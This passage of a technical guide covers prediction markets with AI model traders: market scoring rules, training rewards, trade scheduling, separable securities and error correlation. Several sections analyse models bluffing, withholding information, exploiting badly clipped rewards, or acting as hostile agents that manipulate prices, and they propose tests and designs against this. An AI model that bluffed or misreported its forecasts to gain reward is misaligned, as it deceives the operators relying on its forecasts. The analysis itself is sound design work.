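Even when a model's balance is large enough to cover the trade, risk aversion always leaves a gap between the price and the model's belief. Giving the model another turn doesn't close the gap, because it already holds as many shares as it wants. A second model with the same belief and risk tolerance would move the price from 0.75 to 0.84, even if it had read the same articles. An operator could solve the formula for π if it knew a, but it usually won't.

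Fortnow and Sami describe an older remedy of paying traders in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A trader then cares only about its chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. But when traders act in sequence, expected profits shrink exponentially as the number of traders grows, and no mechanism that works for all degrees of risk aversion can avoid this.

With AI models, the operator can often remove the cause of the caution instead. The caution may come from the code around the model. For example, the agent in *Beyond Forecasting* stakes a quarter of the Kelly bet to guard against noisy forecasts. In an LMSR with b = 100, a model with $100 that followed this rule and believed 80% would stake $15 and move the price from 0.50 to 0.57. That may be sensible for the owner of a real account, but it would leave the operator with a price far from the model's forecast.

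### Profit as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers, each answer receives a reward, and an update makes answers with higher rewards more likely. Suppose the prompt shows a question and the current price p, and the model answers with a new price p′. Its profit is b[s(p′) − s(p)], where s is the log score for the actual outcome.

The standard update is, on average, the expected value of

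reward × ∇ ln P(p′),

where P(p′) is the model's probability of giving that answer and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The old price contributes −b s(p) times the expected value of ∇ ln P(p′). That expected value equals the sum of ∇P(p′) over all answers, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Profit and score therefore give the same expected gradient, apart from the factor b.

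The match is even closer under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward. The term s(p) is the same for the whole group, so it cancels. For a single trade, rewarding profit therefore gives the same training signal as rewarding the score. The model can still use the price in its prompt as evidence. The argument no longer applies if the model trades twice on the same question, because its first trade can affect the price from which its second trade starts.

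Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that subtracting the average of a group of G answers only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G. But GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and this can make honest forecasts suboptimal. In large groups, the update pushes the model toward a distorted forecast in which outcome k has a probability proportional to

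qₖ / (σₖ + ε).

Here qₖ is the honest probability, σₖ is the standard deviation of the sampled answers' scores if outcome k happens, and ε is a small constant. Suppose the honest forecast is 80% and the sampled answers are all close to it. A small change in the answer then affects the score four times as much if the event doesn't happen as if it does. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels this difference, so the update pushes the answer toward 94% instead of 80%.

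Ye and colleagues trained models with and without the division, using the Brier score and then the log score as the reward. The division made forecasts too extreme and worsened both scores. It had no significant effect on how often the top-ranked outcome was correct, so a developer that tracks only accuracy could miss the problem.

### Clipping near 0 and 1

A forecast that gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.1% has a log score of −6.9, and one that gives it 0.0001% scores −13.8. A few such scores can dominate a training update, so developers usually limit them, and how they do this affects how honestly the model forecasts.

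One option is to put a floor under the score, so that any probability below 0.1% for the actual outcome counts as 0.1%. Ye and colleagues show that the score is then no longer proper. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.05% does better by reporting zero, because it scores slightly higher if the event doesn't happen and no lower if it does. Reporting zero is also better for some beliefs above the floor. At a belief of 0.2%, the expected score is −0.0138 for reporting zero and −0.0144 for reporting honestly. Reporting zero is better for all beliefs below about 0.27%, and with a 5% floor that threshold would rise to about 13%.

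It is safer to clip the forecast before scoring it, though this is unnecessary with the Brier score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) raises any answer below 0.1% to 0.1% and lowers any answer above 99.9% to 99.9%. Within these limits, an honest answer is still the best one. The model gains nothing by exaggerating beyond them, but it also has no reason to distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%. A market operator can get the same effect by keeping trades from moving the price outside the limits.

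The developer also has to choose a reward for answers that contain no usable probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes two choices under the negative Brier score, −1 (the worst possible score) and −0.25 (the score for a 50% forecast). Giving −0.25 is equivalent to treating the answer as no trade in a quadratic market that opens at 0.50. With that reward, a model whose forecasts lose money on average could learn to give unusable answers. This might be acceptable in a live market, but during training it would stop the model from learning to forecast.

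### What training has achieved

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) contrasts this with proper scoring of the model's stated confidence. The 1-or-0 reward encourages a model to pick the most likely answer, but a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model is 60% or 99% sure.

Proper-score rewards have improved forecasts in several experiments. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. It also warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalize that outcome. When an unlikely event happens, training rewards whatever reasoning favored it, even if that reasoning was poor, so training needs many questions.

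Turtel and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions from the news. They used five proper scores as rewards and kept the rest of the training setup the same. The table shows results for three of the rewards on 965 new questions. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error |
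|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Log | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Beta(8,8), which emphasizes forecasts near 50% | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

Log and Brier rewards did about equally well, and the small differences between them varied from one training run to another. Of the five models, the log-trained one had the least random noise in its forecasts, which is useful in a market because one noisy trade can set the final price. For an LMSR, the log score is the natural choice because it matches the trading profit. In an LMSR with b = 100, the log-trained model's improvement over the original model would be worth about $4.50 per question.

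Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from 2025, to search a news archive and forecast the same events on several dates. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. (These scores sum the squared errors over all outcomes, so they are not comparable with those in the table.) When the original and trained models were given the same articles, the trained model scored better by about 0.06. Replacing the articles found by the original model with those found by the trained model improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

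Even so, the trained model would have lost money as a trader. Its log score was 0.399 per question below the crowd forecast's, compared with 0.726 below before training. In an LMSR with b = 100 that opened at the crowd forecast, the model would have lost about $40 per question by moving the price to its own forecast, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have lost about $36. A model that also treated the price as evidence should do better, so an operator should include the current price in the training prompts if the model will see it in the market.

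### Asking for a probability or a number of shares

The program can ask a model for a target probability and calculate the trade, or it can ask how many shares the model wants. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* asks for the number of shares, and one of its transcripts shows how this can fail. The trader correctly worked out that Yes had a 75% chance. The price was 0.50 and b was 100, so its best trade was about 110 shares, with an expected profit of £13. Instead, it bought 534 shares, which pushed the price to 0.995 and gave the trade an expected loss of £65 by the trader's own estimate.

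In its private note, this trader described 0.995 as "still below my true belief", which suggests that it was not overshooting as a tactic, although the prompt told it to maximize profit over several rounds and a tactic could in principle have served that goal. The menu of example trades may have contributed to the overshoot. It listed the price impact of buying up to 20 shares and of spending a quarter or more of what the trader could afford. From the opening price, the first group of trades would have moved the price to 0.55 at most and the second to 0.94 at least, so the menu had no example that ended between those prices.

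Traders in the January 2026 markets lost £46 on average, whereas ideal myopic traders would have gained £25. Some of this loss came from poor inferences about other traders' information. Trading volume averaged 1,859 shares per market, against about 1,114 for ideal myopic traders. In April, markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1,105 shares. Stronger models may therefore be better at choosing how much to trade, although a mix of trades that were too large and too small could produce a similar total.

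Having the model state its belief before it trades may help. In the simulated asset market of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), agents' stated expectations predicted their trades much more closely than human investors' expectations usually predict theirs. The paper's explanation is that the model generates its decision from text that includes the stated forecast. But a correct belief can still lead to a trade of the wrong size, as the 534-share purchase shows.

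Asking for a probability spares the agent the arithmetic, but it also lets the agent's overconfidence move the price. The agents in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* usually claimed 90% to 100% confidence, while a single agent was right about 70% of the time. If such an agent moved an LMSR with b = 100 from 0.50 to 0.95, it would lose an average of about $24 per question. If it moved the price to 0.70, matching its actual accuracy, it would earn about $8.

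Asking for a target probability also gives a poorly informed model too much influence. Suppose a model with the trial database has moved the price to 0.80, and the next model's own search suggests 60%. If the second model reports 60%, it replaces the better forecast with its own. If it were asked for a number of shares instead, it could buy 20 No shares and move the price only to 0.77.

For most operators, the target probability is still the better choice, because a wrong number of shares can reflect the model's belief, its caution or its arithmetic, and the operator can't tell which. The prompt should show the current price, ask for a probability that takes the price into account, and let the model decline to trade. The program should record the stated probability and the price reached, so the operator can see when the model's balance was too small to complete the trade.

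## Deciding who trades when, and how often

A model that trades only once on a question has one chance to profit, but if it can return later, its profit also depends on how its first trade affects the other traders, because their trades set the price from which it starts again. It may therefore wait until others have traded. It may also bluff, moving the price away from its own estimate so that others make mistakes it can correct at a profit. The operator can prevent much of this by choosing who trades when, but every schedule has a drawback, and the best one depends on how the models' information is related.

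### Why the last trade is honest

A strategic trader maximizes its total profit over all its trades. On its last trade, it moves the price to its belief, as a myopic trader would, because only the profit on that trade is left to maximize. It can no longer change its earlier profits, and it has no later trade for the new price to influence.

Chen and Waggoner (2017) state in *Informational Substitutes* that, under every strictly proper scoring rule, each trader is honest at its final opportunity in any equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no trader can expect to gain by changing only its own strategy. The result requires each trader to know which opportunity is its last. The trader's belief then includes whatever it has inferred from earlier prices, so an honest last trade can still leave out information that those prices did not reveal.

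### Two traders and three trades

The smallest market in which planning ahead matters has two traders, Alice and Bob. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (2020) calls this the Alice-Bob-Alice market. Bob's only trade and Alice's second trade are both honest, so the only uncertainty is what Alice does in her first trade.

Suppose a drug will be on sale by June if and only if the regulator approves it and its factory passes an inspection. Alice knows the regulator's decision, and Bob knows the inspection result. The two outcomes are independent, and each is equally likely to be good or bad. An LMSR with b = 100 opens at 0.25, the right price for someone who knows neither.

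If Alice trades honestly at once, good news leads her to raise the price to 0.50, for an expected profit of 100 × (0.5 ln 2 + 0.5 ln(2/3)) = $14.4. Bad news leads her to push it toward zero, for a profit of 100 ln(1/0.75) = $28.8. Her average is $21.6. (Profits from moving a price to 0 or 1 are limits that she can only approach.)

If Alice waits, Bob moves the price to 0.50 when the inspection went well and to 0 when it didn't. In the first case, she then knows the answer and earns 100 ln 2 = $69.3 by moving the price to 0 or 1. In the second, she earns nothing. Her average is $34.7, so she should wait. Her information and Bob's are complements, because each is worth more once the other is known.

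Now suppose Alice and Bob each have a noisy signal of whether the regulator will approve another drug. Each signal is right 80% of the time, their errors are independent given the true answer, and the market opens at 0.50. If Alice trades first, she moves the price to 0.80 or 0.20 and expects to earn $19.3. If she waits, Bob moves the price to 0.80 or 0.20 first. She then moves it to 0.94 or 0.06 if their signals agree, which happens 68% of the time, and back to 0.50 if they disagree. The signals are substitutes, so waiting lowers her expected profit to $12.6 and she should trade at once.

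| Expected profit, b = 100 | Complements | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, if she reveals first | $21.6 | $19.3 |
| Alice, if she waits for Bob | $34.7 | $12.6 |
| Alice and Bob together | $56.2 | $31.9 |

The combined profit is the same either way, because the final price reflects both traders' information. In these examples, waiting delays the final forecast but doesn't change it. The delay matters if the operator needs an early forecast, or if the market might close before Alice returns. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2010) compares this behavior to bargaining over how to divide the subsidy.

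### When a bluff pays

Bluffing can earn far more than waiting if the other trader doesn't expect it. Suppose the operator of the first drug market keeps prices between 0.01 and 0.99, and Bob assumes that Alice is honest. Alice knows that the regulator has rejected the drug. She would earn $27.8 by trading honestly. Instead, she raises the price to 0.50, as if she had good news, and expects to lose $40.5 on that trade. Half the time, Bob has good news and moves the price to 0.99. Alice then moves it to 0.01 and earns $459.5. Her expected profit is about $189.

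The same trick fails with substitutes. If Alice's indicator points to approval and she moves the price to 0.20 instead of 0.80, she expects to lose $63.9 at first and recover only $56.0 after Bob has traded, a net loss of $7.9. Honest trading would have earned her $19.3.

If Bob knows that Alice might bluff, he trusts her less. Chen and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a simplified version of the first drug market, in which Alice's opening trade must either be honest or imitate good news. When she has bad news, she bluffs one-third of the time. When Bob has good news, he responds to a price of 0.50 by raising it only to 0.75. Alice then expects $28.8 whether she bluffs or not. Waiting would earn her $34.7, but the simplified game doesn't allow it.

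Without that restriction, the opening strategy that leaves Bob the least profit always keeps the price calibrated. Whenever Alice leaves the price at x, the event has probability x given her strategy and that move. Otherwise, Bob could profit just by correcting the price. A planner therefore does better by withholding information from traders that understand its strategy than by misleading them, but it has a much stronger incentive to bluff against models that accept every price as an honest forecast.

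### Which information makes traders rush or wait

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, give a formula that covers both examples. An honest LMSR trade earns, on average, b times the amount by which it lowers the entropy of the forecast. This average reduction is the mutual information between what the trader knows and the outcome. It is written I(A; W) for Alice's information A and the outcome W, and I(A; W | B) if Bob's information B is already in the price. The advantage of trading early is therefore

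b [I(A; W) − I(A; W | B)] = b [I(A; B) − I(A; B | W)].

The equality holds because swapping any two of A, B and W leaves this difference unchanged. I(A; B) measures how much the two traders' information overlaps, and I(A; B | W) measures how closely their information is linked once the outcome is known. If the signals are independent given the outcome, I(A; B | W) is zero and trading early is at least as good as waiting. If the signals are independent of each other, I(A; B) is zero and waiting is at least as good. The advantage of trading early is $6.6 for the two noisy indicators and −$13.1 for the regulator and the inspection.

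Chen and colleagues extend both cases to any finite number of traders and trades in an LMSR on a yes-or-no question. The traders are risk-neutral and know the joint probabilities of all signals and outcomes. If the signals are independent given the outcome, every signal is informative, and different signals lead to different beliefs, the only equilibrium is for everyone to trade honestly at the first opportunity.

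If the signals are independent instead, honest trading is not an equilibrium when any trader can trade more than once. With an unlimited number of trades, no equilibrium reveals all the traders' information after a finite number of trades. This result requires each trader's signal to matter whatever the others know. The regulator example doesn't meet that condition, because the approval decision is irrelevant after a failed inspection. But the calculation above shows that Alice still prefers to wait.

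Many sets of signals fit neither case. Chen and Waggoner define substitutes and complements more broadly. Signals are substitutes if a signal's expected value to a forecaster falls as the forecaster learns more, and complements if it rises. In the strong version, this must hold even when another trader has revealed only part of its information, or a randomly distorted version of it. If different combinations of signals also always lead to different forecasts, then traders with strict strong substitutes rush to reveal their information in every equilibrium, while those with strict strong complements hold back as long as possible. The converses also hold. For example, if signals are not strong substitutes, then for some order of trading, traders do not rush in any equilibrium free of empty threats.

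One model can have both kinds of information. Suppose two models have read the same press report, and each also has half of a data set that is useless without the other half. Each would want to trade on the press report immediately and keep its half of the data set for later. An operator who saw an early burst of trading could wrongly conclude that the models had nothing left to add.

Whether signals are substitutes also depends on the scoring rule, but Chen and Waggoner show that, in general, no cost function can stop traders from waiting. The operator can do more by choosing which models trade. Models that search the same news mostly have substitute signals, since each can lose its profit to a faster rival. Models with private databases on different parts of a problem are more likely to have complementary signals, and the operator also has the most to learn from them.

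### How a price gets stuck

When traders' information is complementary, they wait to trade, but the price still reaches the correct value. It may never do so if the security is badly chosen. For example, a security based on the same two facts about the drug could pay $1 if exactly one of them is good. This payoff is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, so the market opens at 0.50.

If Alice knows that the regulator approved the drug, the bet pays only if the inspection failed, which is 50% likely. If she knows that the regulator rejected it, the bet pays only if the inspection succeeded, which is also 50% likely. Bob's calculation is the same. Neither can expect to profit from moving the price, so it stays at 0.50, even though together they know the answer. Announcing their forecasts to each other wouldn't help, because both would keep saying 50%. Kong and Schoenebeck call this false consensus.

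This is a practical problem even when the bits are only nearly fair. If the factory had a 51% chance of passing, Alice could reveal what she knows by moving the price to 0.51 or 0.49, but she would earn only about 2 cents when b = 100. Even slight noise in a language model's forecasts would hide such a trade.

False consensus cannot occur when signals are independent given the outcome. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, in this case, if none of n models has information worth more than ε, the information still missing from the price is worth at most nε in total. The price can still be far from the pooled forecast. Suppose b = 100 and none of ten models can expect to earn more than $1 from another trade. The missing information could then be worth $10, which is enough for the price to be 0.50 when the pooled forecast would be 0.72. If the limit is 10 cents per model, the pooled forecast could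 still be 0.57 when the price is 0.50.

### Separable securities

*Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* (Ostrovsky, 2012) identifies the securities that rule out such deadlocks, called separable securities. A security is non-separable if, for some initial probabilities, every trader values it at the same number v whatever signal they receive, even though their pooled information would sometimes give a different value. The exclusive-or bet is non-separable, with v = 0.50.

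The bet that both facts are good is separable. A trader with bad news values it at zero, so the traders can agree on a positive value only if bad news has been ruled out for both of them, and then the correct value is 1. If they agree on zero, the facts cannot both be good, so zero is correct.

More generally, a security is separable if each trader i knows a number xᵢ and the payoff X never falls as the sum S = Σ xᵢ rises. The proof is short:

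1. Suppose every trader values the security at v, whatever its number. Then X − v averages zero for each possible value of xᵢ, so the expected value of (X − v)xᵢ is zero.
2. Adding this up over the traders shows that the expected value of (X − v)S is zero, so X and S are uncorrelated.
3. A payoff that never falls as S rises is positively correlated with S unless it is constant. X must therefore always equal v, which means the price is already right.

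This covers many useful questions, such as whether total sales will exceed a target when each model knows the sales in one region. It doesn't cover the exclusive-or bet, whose payoff rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the number of good facts goes from zero to two.

Ostrovsky's main theorem is that with a separable security, the price converges to the pooled forecast in every equilibrium, even if all the traders are strategic. This holds for any strictly proper scoring rule and any initial probabilities that the traders share. For any non-separable security, there are initial probabilities and an equilibrium for which the price does not converge to the pooled forecast.

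The proof uses an imaginary observer who knows the traders' strategies and sees every price but has no private information. Each new price changes the observer's beliefs, but the expected change is always zero, so the beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled while the security could still have two different values, separability would guarantee that some trader could expect a profit from correcting the price, and that profit would not shrink toward zero, however late the trade. The trader would then be passing up this profit, which cannot happen in an equilibrium.

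### How to design separable securities

*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives an example in which nobody trades until the operator adds a second security. A political analyst knows whether a candidate's results in the Iowa caucus and the general election will match, but not what either result will be. An Iowa resident knows who will win the caucus. If all four combinations of results are equally likely, both value a bet on the general election at 50 cents and neither trades. If the operator also sells a bet on the caucus, the resident trades on that. The analyst sees the caucus price move, works out the general election result and trades on it.

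The operator therefore has to sell a bet on something it may not care about. The surest design is a joint market with one security for every combination of facts, which is always separable but quickly becomes too large. Smaller markets cannot guarantee separability for every way information might be divided among the traders. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and if the event of interest happens in half of them, the operator needs at least 511 non-redundant securities.

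If the operator knows which signals each trader might receive, and the signals together identify the exact state of the world, a single security is enough to reveal them. The operator assigns each possible signal its own power of ten, and the security pays the sum of the powers for the signals the traders received. If two traders each hold one bit, the payoff is 101, 110, 1,001 or 1,010 units, so the final price reveals both bits. However, the operator could pay out only if it later learned what each trader had known. Choosing the smallest adequate set from a list of ordinary bets is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in all cases.

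The operator should avoid bets on whether two facts match. It should also consider what information each model might have but be unable to reveal by trading the main security, and add a few bets on those facts. A drug market could include the inspection result as well as the launch date. If there are only two or three such facts, a joint market is small enough to be the better choice.

### What the theorem leaves out

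Ostrovsky's result describes the limit of infinitely many trades, and he doesn't estimate how many it takes to get close, so an operator should be cautious about relying on it. For a related market with a finite number of trading periods, he proves that if there is one strategic trader, the last price becomes accurate as the number of periods grows. With several strategic traders, his proof needs an extra condition on the equilibrium. He leaves open whether an equilibrium always exists for an ordinary market scoring rule without discounting.

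The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same probabilities, know one another's strategies and can work out exactly what each price implies. AI models from different developers don't obviously meet any of these conditions. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable securities can fail to aggregate traders' information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. How much information the price contains can then depend on the opening price the operator sets. Their experiments confirmed this. They also define a stricter class of "strongly separable" securities that avoids the problem.

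Small changes in what traders know can also make a separable security non-separable, according to *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024). But nearly all securities aggregate information if traders can buy more of it in every period at a low enough price. This is encouraging for AI models that can search between trades, but only if their searches can find what the other traders know. A web search, for example, is unlikely to find a competitor's private trial data.

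### One trade per model

The simplest way to prevent delay and bluffing is to let each model trade once, at a time the operator chooses. Each model's only trade is also its last, so it trades honestly. The operator has to assign the turns because a model that can choose when to trade may still wait. Chen and colleagues show that a trader who can choose whether to go first or second goes first when the traders' signals are independent given the outcome, and second when the signals are independent of each other.

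A model that trades only once can't respond to what later traders reveal. Suppose the operator runs separate markets on the Iowa caucus and the general election, and the analyst has to trade first. The analyst expects the two results to match but doesn't know what either will be, so it has no reason to trade in either market. The resident then corrects the caucus price, but the analyst can't trade again, so the election price stays at 0.50. A joint market avoids this because the analyst can buy the two combinations in which the results match, and the resident can then buy the right one.

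A fixed order is best when the operator knows how the models' information fits together. The operator can then put specialists first and the model best at drawing inferences from prices last. But the order affects what each model earns. With the two noisy indicators, the first trader expects $19.3 and the second $12.6. If two models have the same information, the second earns nothing, so its developer has little reason to pay for research.

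Randomizing the order for each question evens this out, at about $16.0 per trader in the same example, but sometimes the analyst will trade before the resident or a weak model will trade last. It also doesn't stop a model that will trade again from waiting or bluffing. One trade per model in random order is a good default for most operators with many short questions and no clear specialists.

### Making later trades less valuable

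If models need a chance to trade twice, the operator can make the second round less certain. Suppose Alice and Bob each trade once, and the operator then holds a second round with probability c. In the market on the drug's launch, waiting earns Alice $34.7 × c and trading at once earns her $21.6, so she should not wait if c is below 62%. To deter her from bluffing against a trusting Bob, c has to be below 30%.

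The operator should randomize the closing time only after every model has had a turn. If a market with ten models had a 21% chance of closing after each trade, it would reach the tenth model only 12% of the time. Even with a guaranteed first round, a continuation probability c of 25% means that in three out of four markets, the models never get to respond to one another.

With discounting, the second round always takes place, but the market multiplies its profits and losses by c. A risk-neutral trader has the same incentives as before, so the same limits of 62% and 30% apply. Dimitrov and Sami proposed this remedy in 2008, in work later included in *Gaming Prediction Markets*. Their version reduces profits and losses by a further factor of δ as trading continues. If signals are independent given the outcome, honest trading remains the only equilibrium. With two traders whose signals are independent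 of each other, the expected gap between the price and the pooled forecast shrinks exponentially in every equilibrium.

The guaranteed speed depends on δ and on how complementary the signals are. In the example of the regulator and the inspection, with the discount applied after each pair of trades, the gap falls to a tenth within about 40 trades if δ = 0.9, and within 6 or 7 if δ = 0.5.

Discounting an LMSR is the same as lowering b for later trades, so it doesn't increase the worst-case loss, but it does reduce the reward for new evidence. If b is 28.9 in the first round and c is 25%, b falls to 7.2 in the second. A model would then lose money by spending 5 cents on a search to correct a 5-point error near 0.50. Discounting therefore suits questions on which the models have all their information at the start, and works poorly when important news may arrive late.

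The operator could also accept a larger worst-case loss in exchange for honest trading. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, design scoring-rule markets in which even strategic traders are honest, without restricting how their beliefs influence one another. They show that these markets increase the worst-case loss by the smallest amount needed to achieve this. Ban (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, describes three other mechanisms designed to make forecasts both honest and prompt, one of which meets all of his requirements in almost all settings. An operator that doesn't need sequential trading can use one-shot wagers instead.

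### Training models to ignore later trades

A developer can also train a model to maximize only the profit from its current trade. If the model trades several times on a question during training, the developer should reward each trade with only that trade's profit. The profit from later exploiting a bluff then doesn't reinforce the bluff, which loses money on average. Rewarding every trade with the model's total profit would teach it to plan across trades.

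This training lets models trade repeatedly without random closing or lower pay, but it works only if the operator can control or verify it. An independent service may instead train its model on total profit or prompt it to plan ahead. Even with myopic training, the securities must be separable, because Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan prove that perfectly rational myopic traders may otherwise fail to pool their information.

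The operator can test whether its own traders plan in this way by running the same questions twice with fresh copies of each model, telling them in one run that they will trade again and in the other that they won't. If the first trades are consistently closer to the opening price when the models expect to trade again, the models are probably withholding information.

Questions that stay open for months need repeated trades because the evidence changes. The operator can schedule one round a week, with a new random order each time. A model that holds back news that others can also find then risks losing the profit to a competitor before its next turn. A model with the only copy of a database doesn't face that risk, so the operator has the most reason to discount that model's later profits.

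## Choosing which models to admit

A good trading schedule can get models to reveal what they know, but a second model improves the forecast only if it has evidence the first one lacks or makes different mistakes. Ten copies of one model will mostly be right and wrong on the same questions. The operator therefore has to consider how the candidates' errors are related as well as each candidate's accuracy.

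### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N models make estimates whose errors average zero and have variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has an error with variance

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N,

because there are N variances and N(N − 1) covariances to add up. With M independent models, the variance would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

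M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As N grows, M approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| Error correlation | 3 models | 10 models | 40 models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 10 |
| 0.40 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked out such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that they tend to be "remarkably low". *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) gives a forecasting example, in which the US government's combined COVID-19 forecast beat a simple baseline by 34%, whereas unbiased models with independent errors could have beaten it by 97%.

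### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, by Begin, Gho and colleagues, measured this effect in an LMSR with b = 100. The ten traders were copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024. They traded in random order for three rounds per question, using the betting rule described earlier. Each trial had 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer.

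The honest agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten agents counted as about 1.4. The market chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent answering alone. A separate series of runs varied the number of agents:

| Agents | Accuracy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6% | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0% | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0% | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6% | 1.48 |

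These results show that extra copies didn't help, but they don't show that the market was worse than a single agent. The 67.6% figure has a margin of 5.2 points either way, and another run with ten honest agents scored 70.4%. The paper also lists 67.6% as the result for a market with one hostile agent. Correlation may not fully explain the poor result, since the agents' overconfidence and heuristic betting rule also affected the final price.

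Using models from different families lowered the correlation between agents' errors. Begin and colleagues ran Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models of similar size separately, without a market. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. That raises the effective number of independent agents in a group of ten from 1.4 to 2.2. The paper doesn't report how accurate a mixed market was, so the improvement in the price's accuracy is only a prediction from the formula.

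Giving the ten Llama agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with the roles and 70.4% without them, a difference within the margin of error. Raising the randomness of the model's answers lowered the correlation further, to 0.21 at the highest setting, but accuracy fell to 61.9%. Agents that guess at random also have uncorrelated errors, so a low correlation is useful only if the models remain accurate.

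### Does preference training make errors more alike?

Begin and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favor answers that people or other models rated highly. Their evidence comes from model families whose developers released versions from before and after this step.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
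|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tülu 3, 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Tülu results are more convincing, since the Princeton model was close to guessing before preference training. However, the correlations appear to be between copies of the same version, so they would rise whenever training made a model answer more consistently, even if it became no more similar to other developers' models. An operator can avoid correlation between copies by admitting only one copy of each model.

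Studies disagree about which training step most reduces the variety of a model's answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also tested Tülu 3 and found that its answers to open-ended questions were already very similar before preference training, which made them only slightly more so. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found that an earlier fine-tuning step and preference training reduced variety by similar amounts in another model. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), preference training removed 4% of the original variety in one version of Olmo 3 and 23% in another version trained on different data. None of these studies measured whether different models make the same forecasting errors, so an operator should test its candidates instead of judging them by their training method.

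### Hostile traders

Begin and colleagues also told some agents to identify the truth and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments before giving a final answer.

| Honest and hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

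Debate did better than the market when at least half the agents were honest, but worse when most were hostile. A single honest agent scored 70.2%, higher than the market in every row.

The hostile agents were probably not very good at their task. Their errors had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest agents' errors, but the correlation would have been about −0.70 if the hostile agents had reliably bet against what an honest copy would have chosen. A hostile agent that misidentifies the truth ends up betting on the correct answer, so more capable attackers could do more damage.

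An LMSR makes attacks expensive. An attacker that lowers the correct answer's price from p to p′ loses b ln(p/p′). With b = 100, lowering the price from 0.90 to 0.50 costs $59, and lowering it further to 0.10 costs another $161. An honest trader that reverses the attack earns what the attacker lost.

But a correct price near 1 is less protected than this suggests, because pulling it down to 0.50 never costs more than b ln 2, or $69. Each agent in the experiment started with $100, so one attacker could afford this on the first question, and no single honest agent could then afford to restore the price to 0.90. The market is therefore vulnerable if the honest traders are short of money or the attacker trades last. It is also vulnerable when the honest traders are unsure, since moving the price from a correct 0.55 to 0.45 costs only $20. If they all make the same mistake, the price will be wrong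 even without an attack.

An attacker that carries its balance from one question to the next eventually runs out of money. An operator that instead gives every model a fresh balance for each question loses this protection, and should track each model's total profit and suspend any that keep losing. Losses won't deter a trader that gains more outside the market than it loses in it.

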